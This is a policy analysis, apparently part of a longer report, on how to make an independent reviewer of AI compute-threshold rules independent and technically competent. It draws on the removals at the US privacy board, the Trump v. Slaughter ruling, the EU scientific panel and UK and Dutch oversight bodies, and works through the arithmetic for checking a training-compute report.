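| Multi-member board in the executive (US privacy board) | President, with Senate consent | No express limit; before the courts | Congress | Wide access to executive files | The president appoints the members and runs the programmes they review |
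| Office of the legislature (US Government Accountability Office) | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | Congress, for listed causes or by impeachment | Congress | Right to agency records, which agencies may resist | Congress wrote the laws under review |
| Expert panel attached to a regulator (EU scientific panel) | European Commission | Commission controls renewal | Commission | Through the Commission | Members advise on the decisions they would review |
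| AI testing institute | Department | Usually at the department's discretion | Department | Models, often by agreement with companies | The institute may help to run the rules |

The British arrangement has produced real criticism, including Anderson's disclosure of what police were doing with travellers' phones, even though its formal protections look the weakest. Reviewers have been senior lawyers who could return to their practices, and forty years of custom make it awkward for a minister to suppress a report. A new compute office would have no such custom, and a specialist in AI chips may hope for a later job with the regulator or one of the companies. Copying the formal terms of the British post would therefore miss the custom and career security that matter more to the reviewer's independence.

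Australia puts more of the protection for its Independent National Security Legislation Monitor into law. But a government that is unhappy with the Monitor can still decline to offer a second term or try to abolish the office, as the government did in 2014.

An office of the legislature is more independent of the ministers whose work it examines. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term and so does not need to seek reappointment. However, much of the GAO's work begins with a request from a congressional committee, and the committee that wrote a compute threshold may be reluctant to find out that it was wrong. A GAO unit for compute rules would therefore need a standing instruction to review them without waiting for a request.

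### Why a testing institute would be reviewing its own work

Governments that set up AI testing institutes already employ people who can tell whether a reported training run is plausible. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Giving one of them the reviewer's job as well would be quick and cheap.

Suppose an institute helps a regulator choose a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and writes the method for counting later fine-tuning. It then uses developers' reports to decide which models to test. Two years later, the legislature asks the institute whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the reports are worth the effort. The institute would be judging a threshold it recommended, a counting method it wrote, and reports its own testers rely on. Even honest staff could find it hard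 to conclude that the reports should stop.

Relations with companies are a further difficulty. Where developers give the institute access to unreleased models by agreement, they can also limit that access. If the institute publishes a finding that a developer has exaggerated the burden of reporting, its next test may be harder to arrange.

Putting the institute's reviewers on a separate floor doesn't solve the problem, because the same director still signs off on both teams' work and divides the budget between them. An institute is better used as an outside source of help and evidence. It can lend the reviewer staff for a particular calculation and submit evidence like any other body, and the reviewer can say publicly when the institute's advice turned out badly. The United States has another reason to keep the reviewer out of the Commerce Department, which issued the remote-access rule and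 would also house the new Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The American body most like a standing reviewer is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. A court brief by eleven Democratic Members of Congress (2025) recounts its history. Congress created the Board in 2004, with members who served at the president's pleasure and under his general supervision. The White House then extensively edited the Board's first report to Congress. In 2007 Congress moved the Board out of the Executive Office of the President and made it an independent agency within the executive branch. It also deleted the language that let the president remove members at will, but did not specify when he could remove them.

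The rebuilt Board has five seats and needs a quorum of three members in office to act. The law requires the president to choose members for their expertise, without regard to party, and the Senate confirms them. Agencies must give the Board access to their records, including classified ones. If an official refuses, the head of the agency must ensure that the Board gets access.

This access produced results that Congress had struggled to get alone. In 2014 the Board reported that the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records was highly invasive and of limited intelligence value, and Congress ended the programme the following year. Two senators wrote that the CIA had withheld the full extent of a bulk collection programme even from the Senate Intelligence Committee until the Board delivered another report. The Board was also willing to oppose the sitting president. Section 702 of the Foreign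 Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their communications with Americans. In 2023, according to a news report by Tucker, the Board's three Democratic members recommended that agencies get court approval before looking at Americans' communications collected under Section 702, although the Biden administration objected.

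The brief slightly overstates the Board's influence by claiming that almost half of the recommendations in the 2023 report became law in 2024. Its own table lists ten out of 26, which is still a good result for an office that can only advise. Some of the ten were only partly adopted, and they did not include the court-approval proposal.

#### Removals and litigation

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed members of the Board telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The president removed all three Democrats, leaving one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

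With a single member, the Board could not issue reports or advice in its own name, begin new projects, or ask the Attorney General to subpoena a witness. The president caused this just by dismissing three members and nominating no replacements, without anyone abolishing the Board or changing its mandate.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful and ordered the government to treat both men as members. He accepted that the statute did not expressly protect members from removal, but found that Congress had implied this protection when it made the Board independent.

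The order lasted less than six weeks before three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended it on 1 July 2025 while the government appealed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, D.C. Circuit). The judges thought the government would probably win, because Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power of removal and had not done so here. Courts had sometimes read protection from removal into a silent statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the Board analyses what the executive does and gives advice. The judges also considered the argument that the removals would leave the Board without a quorum, but decided that it did not change the result.

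The full appeals court refused to reconsider that order. In October 2025, it postponed the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeals court heard argument in November 2026. The former members' lawyer relied on changes Congress made in 2007, when it moved the Board out of the president's office and deleted the clause on removal, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026). Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026) reported that the court was weighing removals at two boards that month. A few days earlier, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) had urged the court to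 side with the Board's former members.

After nearly two years of litigation, a victory now might not revive the Board. Judge Walton's order gave LeBlanc a term until January 2028, but Felten's term had already expired, and he could have stayed on until January 2026 at the latest. If LeBlanc came back and Williams was still there, the Board would have two members and would need a third.

#### The staff report of April 2026

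The Board still published work after losing its quorum. In October 2024, it had adopted a policy that allowed staff to finish and publish work already under way if the quorum lapsed. Members approved a new review of Section 702 in December 2024, and on 2 April 2026, shortly before the law was due to expire, the staff published the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Williams is the only Board member named in it. According to a footnote, no Board with a quorum had voted on the report or approved it.

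The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms had so far improved privacy protection. FBI searches for information about Americans fell by about 87 per cent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff took this mostly as evidence that the reforms had worked, but worried that paperwork and fear of punishment for mistakes were leading some agents to avoid searches they should make.

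Critics immediately questioned the report's independence. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee who had also joined the court brief, told Nextgov (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*) that the president had illegally removed the other members and that the remaining member, who had served in the first Trump administration, was now calling for more warrantless spying. "No one should fall for it," he added. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the Board was meant to be an independent body with several members and was no longer independent or multi-member. The Board replied that it "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules that a full quorum adopted in October 2024.

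Wyden's summary is harsher than the text, which raises a concern about missed threats but does not call for more FBI searches. The Board's reply is accurate but does not address its critics' complaint. They said that one member effectively controlled what came out, which the rules allow. They did not accuse the staff of breaking the rules. According to the members of Congress, any remaining Board member can block a staff report. Staff also cannot widen a project beyond what the full Board approved, even if they find something new, and nobody can attach a dissent.

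The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a law blog post, called the report comprehensive and found in it a strong case for renewing the law. But a second member might have questioned some points. Searches fell overall from 2023 to 2025, but the intelligence agencies' own figures, released the same day as the report, show a rise from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. A secret court ruling dated 17 March, about two weeks before the report, also raised concerns. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. The public staff report states that the FBI had put all the new search requirements into effect, though it also mentions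 privacy risks from an earlier filter function. The classified version may discuss these issues in more detail.

No one can know whether a full Board would have written something different. A compute reviewer with a depleted board would face the same doubt about its reports, however good its staff. If its last member reported that a customer-identification rule was working well, cloud companies and civil liberties groups would argue about the member rather than the rule.

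### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, from removal by the president. Previously, the president could remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The ruling overturned what was left of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that upheld this protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who wields part of that power must answer to him, and that they answer to him only if he can dismiss them.

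The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises that power when it carries out an instruction from Congress against private parties. As examples, it cited the commission's making binding rules, deciding cases itself, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States.

The decision directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service describes as now on precarious footing. The Court said nothing definite about inferior officers, who work under a superior appointed by the president. It also left open how the ruling applies to courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. In a separate case the same day, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting,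 asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get this treatment and predicted chaos in the lower courts.

Those courts have begun to take up the questions left open. Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) reports that in October the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving in place a ruling that the president can remove her at will. *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026) describes judges testing whether the board that regulates credit unions is enough like the Federal Reserve to share its protection. A compute reviewer would have no comparable history to support a claim to that protection.

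Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board has asked the European Commission to examine whether the ruling weakens an agreement on transatlantic data transfers, because the agreement relied partly on the trade commission's independence. The agreement stays in force for now. A foreign regulator deciding whether to share compute reports with the U.S. government could reasonably ask whether the ruling also weakens the independence of whoever reviews how those reports are used.

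### Power over companies or protection from the president

These cases suggest that the more power Congress gives a federal compute reviewer over companies, the easier it becomes to argue that the office exercises executive power and that the president may remove its head at will. This is an inference from the Court's reasoning, since no court has considered an office of this kind.

If Congress let the reviewer order a cloud provider to hand over 20,000 customer files, with a fine for refusal, the reviewer would be carrying out an instruction from Congress against a private party. That is close to the Court's own description of executive power. A lawyer could still defend the protection for the reviewer's members, because the Court's three examples do not include demanding documents, but it would be unwise to design an office that depends on that defence. Congress would have a better argument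 for protecting the members if the reviewer only read the regulator's files and published advice, because that work is further from the Court's examples.

That argument might not succeed, however. The privacy board has almost no power over private parties, but its members have so far lost in the appeals court because the statute does not address removal. Congress could fix that by specifying that the president may remove a compute reviewer only for neglect of duty or misconduct. *Slaughter* left unsettled whether such a clause would hold for a purely advisory body inside the executive branch, and the majority's broad language about a single president gives some reason for doubt.

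The alternative is to put the reviewer in the legislative branch, but the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* limits what such a reviewer could do. A deficit-reduction law had given the Comptroller General the task of working out spending cuts, which the president then had to order. The Court struck this arrangement down because Congress could remove the Comptroller General by resolution for causes listed in statute. It held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, since Congress could then use the threat of dismissal to control the execution of its own statutes.

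A GAO unit therefore could not fine a developer, grant an exemption or raise the threshold. But a standing reviewer should not do those things anyway, so the constitutional limits on an office in Congress are a smaller drawback than they first appear.

The practical drawback of placing the reviewer outside the executive is reduced access. The brief for the privacy board's former members argues that the board's position inside the executive let it see internal deliberations that officials would try to keep from Congress. Even on major surveillance programmes, officials have sometimes briefed only eight senior members of Congress, who could not discuss what they heard with their staff. The former members wanted to preserve the board, so they had every reason to stress this advantage, but the CIA episode supports their argument.

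An office's label also doesn't settle which branch it belongs to. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* describes the administration asking an appeals court to let it remove the office's head. The office has both regulatory and advisory tasks, which probably makes it more vulnerable than the GAO. It is therefore sensible for a drafter to keep regulatory work out of a reviewer's office, wherever that office sits.

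On balance, a unit of the GAO is the safer federal host, provided that Commerce, or whichever agency runs the rule, uses its own powers to collect reports and customer records from companies. The reviewer would have a right to read what the agency holds. If the agency failed to ask for something important, the reviewer could say so publicly, and a congressional committee could subpoena the information. The reviewer would learn less, and later, than an office that could compel companies directly, but the president could not end a review unilaterally.

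These limits come from the president's power under the federal Constitution. If California or New York sets up a reviewer for its own AI law, the state constitution governs instead.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has the nearest thing to a dedicated expert body for compute thresholds. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects members for their scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, may not take instructions from anyone on their panel work, and must publicly declare their interests. The Commission's 2025 rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

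The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert. It can send the AI Office a reasoned warning if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. Suppose that a developer uses a much more efficient method to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold for the Act's presumption. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission based on compute alone. If the panel's members see that the model matches larger models in tests, they can issue an alert. The Commission may then ask the developer for information, evaluate the model and designate it as posing systemic risk, or it may disagree and take no action.

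Alerts are a useful correction when technical progress has overtaken a threshold, and other legislatures could copy them. However, each alert only identifies a particular model that deserves attention. Alerts are not a way to report that the 10^25 threshold is wrong, that notifications have gone unread, or that the rules burden small developers more than their benefits justify.

The panel's position would also make such findings awkward. The Commission chooses its members and decides whether to renew them, and the panel advises the Commission on which models to classify and how to test them. If the panel then reviewed the classification rules, it would be judging its own advice. Under the Act, the Commission evaluates the law and reports to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Individual panel members may well be more independent of industry than any single reviewer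 could be, but they are not independent of the regulator, which matters most for a reviewer of the Act itself. An independent EU reviewer would sit outside the Commission and report directly to the Parliament, with the panel among its best sources of evidence.

### One reviewer or several

Before Australia created its Monitor, an Australian Senate committee proposed an office with three members on staggered terms. Parliament chose a single Monitor instead. The committee's idea is worth reconsidering for compute rules, because one person is unlikely to understand administrative law, chip design and the cloud business equally well.

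A panel also lets members publish their disagreements. The privacy board's members split over its 2023 report, and the minority wrote seven recommendations of its own. Congress adopted four of them in whole or in part, a higher share than it adopted of the majority's. A single reviewer with the majority's views might have left the minority's recommendations out, and legislators would have been less informed. The drawback is that each side in a political dispute can quote only the part of the report that supports it.

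Staggered terms are meant to provide continuity, but one government can still appoint most of a panel. If three members serve six-year terms and one seat falls vacant every two years, a government in office for four years will fill two of the three seats without dismissing anyone. With nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant every three years, and a four-year government will fill one or two. Longer terms alone won't rule out a majority chosen by one government, so a panel also needs a rule about who chooses its members. The opposition or a legislative committee could nominate at least one.

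Staggered terms keep members' terms from all expiring at once, but they don't protect members from removal. The privacy board's members had staggered terms, and the president removed three of them in the same week.

A single reviewer is faster and cheaper than a panel, and easier to hold responsible for a bad report. The office doesn't need a quorum, but one departure can leave it unable to function. In a parliamentary system, the best compromise is probably a single reviewer with a permanent deputy and two or three part-time technical advisers who have the right to publish a separate opinion. The reviewer decides what goes into the report, so no colleague can block it. If the post falls vacant, the deputy takes over by law, without a new appointment. A panel makes more sense where the parties do not trust each other to choose one person, but the people drafting the law have to plan for empty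 seats from the beginning.

### Protections a drafter can use

**Fixed terms.** The reviewer should serve a single term, long enough to outlast the government that appointed them. Six years would be enough in most countries. The Comptroller General's 15-year term offers more security, but an expert appointed today would still be in office long after their knowledge of training methods was out of date. The statute should list the grounds for removal. Judge Walton inferred protection from the privacy board's design, but the appeals court's order shows that an inference may offer little protection. Where the constitution allows the government to remove the reviewer anyway, the law can at least require the government to give the legislature written reasons, although a US president might challenge even that.

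An outgoing member can fill a gap by staying on until a successor arrives, as Felten could for a year. But a member whom the government can replace at any moment has a reason to please it. Limiting this extension to six or twelve months keeps the gap short and prevents the member from staying indefinitely.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by setting quorum requirements for commissions, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. It also mentions requiring supermajority votes, so that the president's party would need the support of at least one minority member. Both ideas can restrain a president who wants to use a regulator, but they would weaken a watchdog, because a president who didn't want a report could block it by leaving seats empty. A compute reviewer should therefore need a quorum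 for very few actions. Three members might have to agree before the office adopts a formal recommendation in its own name, while any one member could begin a review, request records or publish a signed opinion.

The regulator's ministry should not control the reviewer's budget, because it could punish a critical report by cutting funds, without dismissing anyone. The reviewer should request its funding directly from the legislature, which could approve the money for a whole term at once. If drafters prefer to tie the budget to the regulator's, so that the two grow together, the law should also set a minimum. One per cent of a regulator's budget of $40 million is $400,000, which might pay for two or three specialists and leave nothing for travel, secure computers or legal advice. The law should also let the reviewer hire its own staff, because officials on loan from the ministry will eventually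 want to return there.

**Power to publish during vacancies.** The privacy board's October 2024 policy is worth copying in part. Without it, the Board would have sent Congress no report on Section 702 in 2026. A compute statute could correct the policy's weaknesses. Staff should be able to finish reviews that the law requires, even if no member ever approved the project, and to pursue new evidence. No single member should have a veto. The cover should state that the members have not endorsed the findings, and any member, including one the government has just removed, should be able to attach a short signed statement if it reveals nothing secret.

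The statute should also specify figures that staff must publish every year, even when the office has no head, so that a government can't stop publication by leaving the post vacant. These could include the number of compute reports received, the number of customers who went through identity checks, and the number of times the regulator passed records to another agency.

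## Recruiting technical expertise and checking a compute report

To check whether compute reports are accurate, the reviewer needs staff who can redo the arithmetic and know which inputs to distrust. This is harder than finding out how many reports were filed, which the regulator can quickly provide. In a hypothetical case, a developer notifies the European Commission that it trained a model with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the reviewer's staff choose to check its report.

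### Calculating the total in two ways

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) set out two methods of estimating training compute and let developers use either. A checker should use both, because the two methods start from different records.

One method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

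Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in practice, falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. In the example, the cloud provider's records, which staff would normally read at the regulator, list 16,384 accelerators (chips built for AI) over 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. The manufacturer gives a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for each chip, and the developer reports 40 per cent utilisation:

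16,384 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works backwards to calculate the adjustment. The developer reports 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.4 × 10^13 tokens (14 trillion):

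6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The totals differ by about 1 per cent, but the developer supplied the utilisation figure and could have chosen it to make them match. The provider's records establish only the number of chips and the training time. At 30 per cent utilisation, the hardware total drops to about 2.5 × 10^25. An engineer can check the utilisation figure against the training logs. To get through 14 trillion tokens in 60 days, each chip must process about 165 tokens per second. If a few randomly chosen hours of logs show a rate closer to 124, utilisation was about 30 per cent and the model can't have been trained on 14 trillion tokens in that time.

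For this report, the disagreement would not change the developer's legal position, because the run would drop under 10^25 only if utilisation were below 12 per cent. With a third as many chips, it could change that position, because the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 at 40 per cent utilisation and 0.85 × 10^25 at 30 per cent. The Commission also accepts an estimate that the developer honestly judges to be within 30 per cent of the reported figure, provided that the developer documents its assumptions. On that basis, 2.5 × 10^25 is close enough to the reported 3.4 × 10^25.

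Several mistakes would produce a much larger error than a wrong utilisation figure. The model formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token, so a checker who enters the full parameter count will overstate their compute. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its real total would be about 3.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. A checker who overlooks repeated data will understate compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so entering the size of the dataset would give an answer 164 times too small.

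A checker can also make mistakes over precision, the number of bits in each operation. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, but many recent chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A checker who applies the 16-bit peak speed to an 8-bit run on such a chip will report about half the true total.

The hardware records may also be less independent than they seem. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers' billing and basic technical data are probably enough to identify a large training run and measure its compute. But they note that some AI companies run their own data centres or work with one exclusive partner, in which case both sets of records come from the same company or from close partners. Electricity bills offer a rough outside check. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling,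 the example run would draw about 23 megawatts, so a site that drew only 10 megawatts could not have hosted it.

### What is harder to count

The example covers one long pass over text, whereas the AI Act covers all the computation a developer uses to improve a model before deployment. The European Commission considers a complete list of what to count impossible because methods change quickly. Its general rule is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

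| Activity | Does it count towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training behind any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule implies yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
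| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Research that improves the model only through what staff learn | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. The compute for these adjustments clearly counts, because the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute. Suppose the example model makes 16 attempts at each of five million problems and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating them takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training on all of them takes another 3.8 × 10^24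 FLOP. A developer that counted only the training would leave out a quarter of the total. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the compute for generating them should probably count, but a company could argue otherwise. The guidelines also exclude the compute for training a reward model, which scores attempts, but don't address the compute for running it.

**Synthetic data** is material that a model generates for training. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if the developer discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, it counts none of that compute. This exemption makes sense because a failed batch did not improve the model, but the developer decides which batches failed and keeps the only records. The developer can also exclude the compute by publishing the data.

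**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model presumably does. If the developer instead builds the small model from a cut-down copy of the large model's weights, it must include the compute used to train those weights. So two small models with similar abilities could have totals that differ by a factor of ten, and only one developer would have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute.

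**Fine-tuning** is further training on a narrower set of material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 3.4 × 10^25 is slightly over 1.1 × 10^25, so a company could add more compute than the threshold for a whole new model and still not count as a provider. The FRONTIER Act includes later fine-tuning in its 10^26 total, so one model may correctly have different totals under the two laws.

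These gaps matter more to a reviewer than whether one company's total was 3.4 or 3.2 × 10^25. If five developers have handled reinforcement learning in five ways, the figures in the regulator's table of reports don't measure the same thing.

### The skills a reviewer needs

The machine-learning engineer should have experience helping to train a large model, since someone who knows the formula only from textbooks won't notice that a model is sparse or that the developer has left out the attempts made during reinforcement learning. Someone who has run data centres can tell from the job records whether 16,384 chips worked on one run or on several smaller ones, and how the hours when chips were broken were accounted for.

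A statistician is useful once there is more than one report. Errors within the 30 per cent margin should fall on both sides of the true figure. If a dozen developers report totals just under 10^25 and none just over it, the margin may be helping companies avoid the duty. Checking customer identification also requires sampling. The office would need to read about 380 randomly selected files to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share of 20,000 customers have nothing to do with frontier AI.

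The lawyer's job is to notice that an exemption for training a reward model may not cover running it. Export control needs its own specialist because the November 2026 rule uses a different measure, total processing performance, which depends on the number of bits in each operation as well as on speed. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score under that rule at either setting, but running it at 8 bits adds twice as many operations per second to the EU total. This specialist also knows how to find out who owns the Singapore subsidiary that rented the chips.

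### How oversight bodies find technologists

#### The UK panel

British surveillance oversight relies on a part-time panel for technical advice. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set up the Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on the impact of changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers with less intrusion into privacy. Under the Act's *Advisory bodies* provisions, the Commissioner appoints as many members as he thinks necessary, and the panel reports to him every year and sends ministers a copy. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the panel's advice can't constrain judges' decisions on whether to approve warrants. In November 2026 the panel had five members: its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, a professor of probability, a professor of computing, and two engineers with long careers in government and industry.

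Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that panel members have contracts for 20 days a year, though Calder works more than that. The panel had six members in 2024, so their contracts covered 120 days. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* describes arrangements under which 13 judges gave the office 80 days each, or 1,040 in total. The office spent £15.3 million in 2024/25, including almost £11 million on pay for staff, judges and the panel. The Home Secretary provides the office's staff and money, and cut its allocation for the following year by about 4 per cent.

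The panel has achieved a good deal in the few days it works. In 2018 its members helped inspectors identify serious deficiencies in the computer systems where MI5, the domestic security service, kept data gathered under warrant. In 2019 the panel helped inspectors again as they spent 48 days at MI5 over four visits. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* calls that support crucial. The panel also briefed James Renwick in London in November 2019, while he was reviewing Australia's encryption law. It has published explanations of encryption and cloud computing, and papers on what makes surveillance intrusive. In 2025 it added a framework for judging whether using an AI model is proportionate, which IPCO (2025) presents as a practical aid rather than a substitute for the legal test.

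The arrangement's main weakness is that the panel helps only when somebody consults it. In January 2025 the Home Secretary reportedly ordered Apple to give the authorities a way into encrypted data. Computer Weekly understands that the Commissioner approved the order without asking the panel, although his office will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists. Calder told the magazine that judges take the panel's advice very seriously and that nobody had ignored it in her time. She may well be right, but outsiders can't check. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggested there was a case for more openness about the advice and what the judges did with it. A compute reviewer could provide some of that openness by recording in each report which technical questions it put to its advisers and whether it accepted their answers.

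#### The Dutch board member

The Dutch review board, the TIB, gives a technologist a vote, as the US privacy board did when the computer scientist Edward Felten was a member. The TIB must approve hacking, interception and other special powers before the intelligence services use them. It has two members with judicial experience and one with technical expertise. Its annual report for 2025 counts 4,615 requests, about 89 a week, and the board found 206 of them unlawful.

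One of those refusals shows why the third seat is useful. The military intelligence service had asked for permission to hack a target but had not described the specific technical risks. The board already knew that such risks existed, and ruled that the minister could not have made an informed judgement about proportionality without a description of them. A board of lawyers might have missed the omission. Technical knowledge did not prevent every error, however. In another case, the country's highest administrative court annulled a refusal because the board had misunderstood both the scope of the permission and how the service planned to reduce the data.

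Bert Hubert, a software entrepreneur, held the technical seat until he resigned in September 2022 over a bill to widen the services' powers. *On my resignation as regulator of the Dutch intelligence and security services* objects that the bill would mostly eliminate his role of analysing technical risk and would move much of the oversight from before an operation to during or after it. Hubert argues that a requirement for advance approval partly enforces itself, because a service that overloads or confuses the board doesn't get permission. An office that reviews events afterwards lacks this leverage. It needs more technical staff, who are hard to recruit, and a government can weaken it by underfunding it.

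The law took effect in July 2024 and ended the board's advance approval for some powers. But Hubert seems to have been too pessimistic about the technical role, since the board refused the hacking request under that law. His warning about staffing applies directly to a compute reviewer, which would work after the event. The Dutch board has since complained that refusals and appeals together take up much of its small staff's time. The CTIVD, which oversees the same services during and after operations, reported that its complaints department had only recently recovered from a staff shortage.

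Hubert also said that he could not criticise the bill in public as a board member, because the board works within existing law, and that he had to leave in order to speak. A compute reviewer should avoid this restriction and let its technical staff publish their views on whether a compute threshold still makes sense.

#### Canada's in-house team

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which examines intelligence work after it happens, employs its own technologists. Having technologists on staff suits review better than approval, because a reviewer can spend months on one question. A British panel member who serves 20 days a year could hardly follow a single system through its logs, contracts and user permissions.

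### Employees, secondees, panels and contractors

A compute reviewer could hire its own specialists, borrow them, appoint a panel or buy help by the day. Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring, because AI companies pay experienced training engineers several times what a civil servant earns. A small public office can't match that, but it can still attract people who want a few years of public work, especially academics, and engineers who have already made their money. The law should let the office pay above the civil service scale for two or three posts, because leaving the machine-learning post vacant would hurt the office more than paying the extra salary.

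Secondees, who come on loan from another employer, bring current knowledge and may already have security clearance. But engineers on loan from the regulator would be no more independent than officials on loan from its ministry. An engineer on loan from an AI company should never see a rival's training records. Universities are the safest source, as long as the secondee's laboratory doesn't depend on a company's money or free computing time.

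A panel costs little and brings in people who wouldn't take a full-time post. But if a full check of one report takes 15 working days, a member on the British terms could do only one a year. Contractors can fill a specific gap, such as reading a data centre's power records, at the market rate, but the office still needs someone on staff with enough expertise to judge their work.

Security clearance slows every recruitment route. The British panel began recruiting in September 2017 and held its first formal meeting in December 2018. The office had recruited two more members by January 2021, but they did not join until that November, although the pandemic may explain part of the delay. When the panel needed a new chair in 2022, the office appointed Calder from within, partly because she already had clearance. Most of a compute reviewer's files would contain commercial secrets rather than state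 secrets, so new staff could start on those under a confidentiality agreement while waiting for clearance.

Security clearance can also give the reviewed body influence over who reviews it. The British office tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as head of investigations. MI5 complained that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with secrets, and the Home Office refused him clearance. According to Computer Weekly, a court found the refusal unfair, but the office had already dropped the appointment. A body other than the regulator should decide on clearances for a compute reviewer, and a candidate should be able to appeal before the job goes to someone else.

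Knowledge of training methods goes out of date even when staff stay. An engineer who left industry before reinforcement learning became a large part of training might check the pretraining run on text correctly but overlook the compute used for reinforcement learning. Terms of three or four years for the engineering posts, with some paid research time each year, would help keep the staff's knowledge current. The panel members' terms should end in different years so that the panel always includes someone who recently worked in the field.

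### Shareholdings, cooling-off periods and recusal

The people who best understand compute reports have usually worked for the companies that file them. A ban on former employees would leave the office with few candidates, and past employment is a poor guide to loyalty. Hubert had once worked for the Dutch civil intelligence service that he later oversaw, yet he resigned from the oversight role in protest at the service's new powers, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable.

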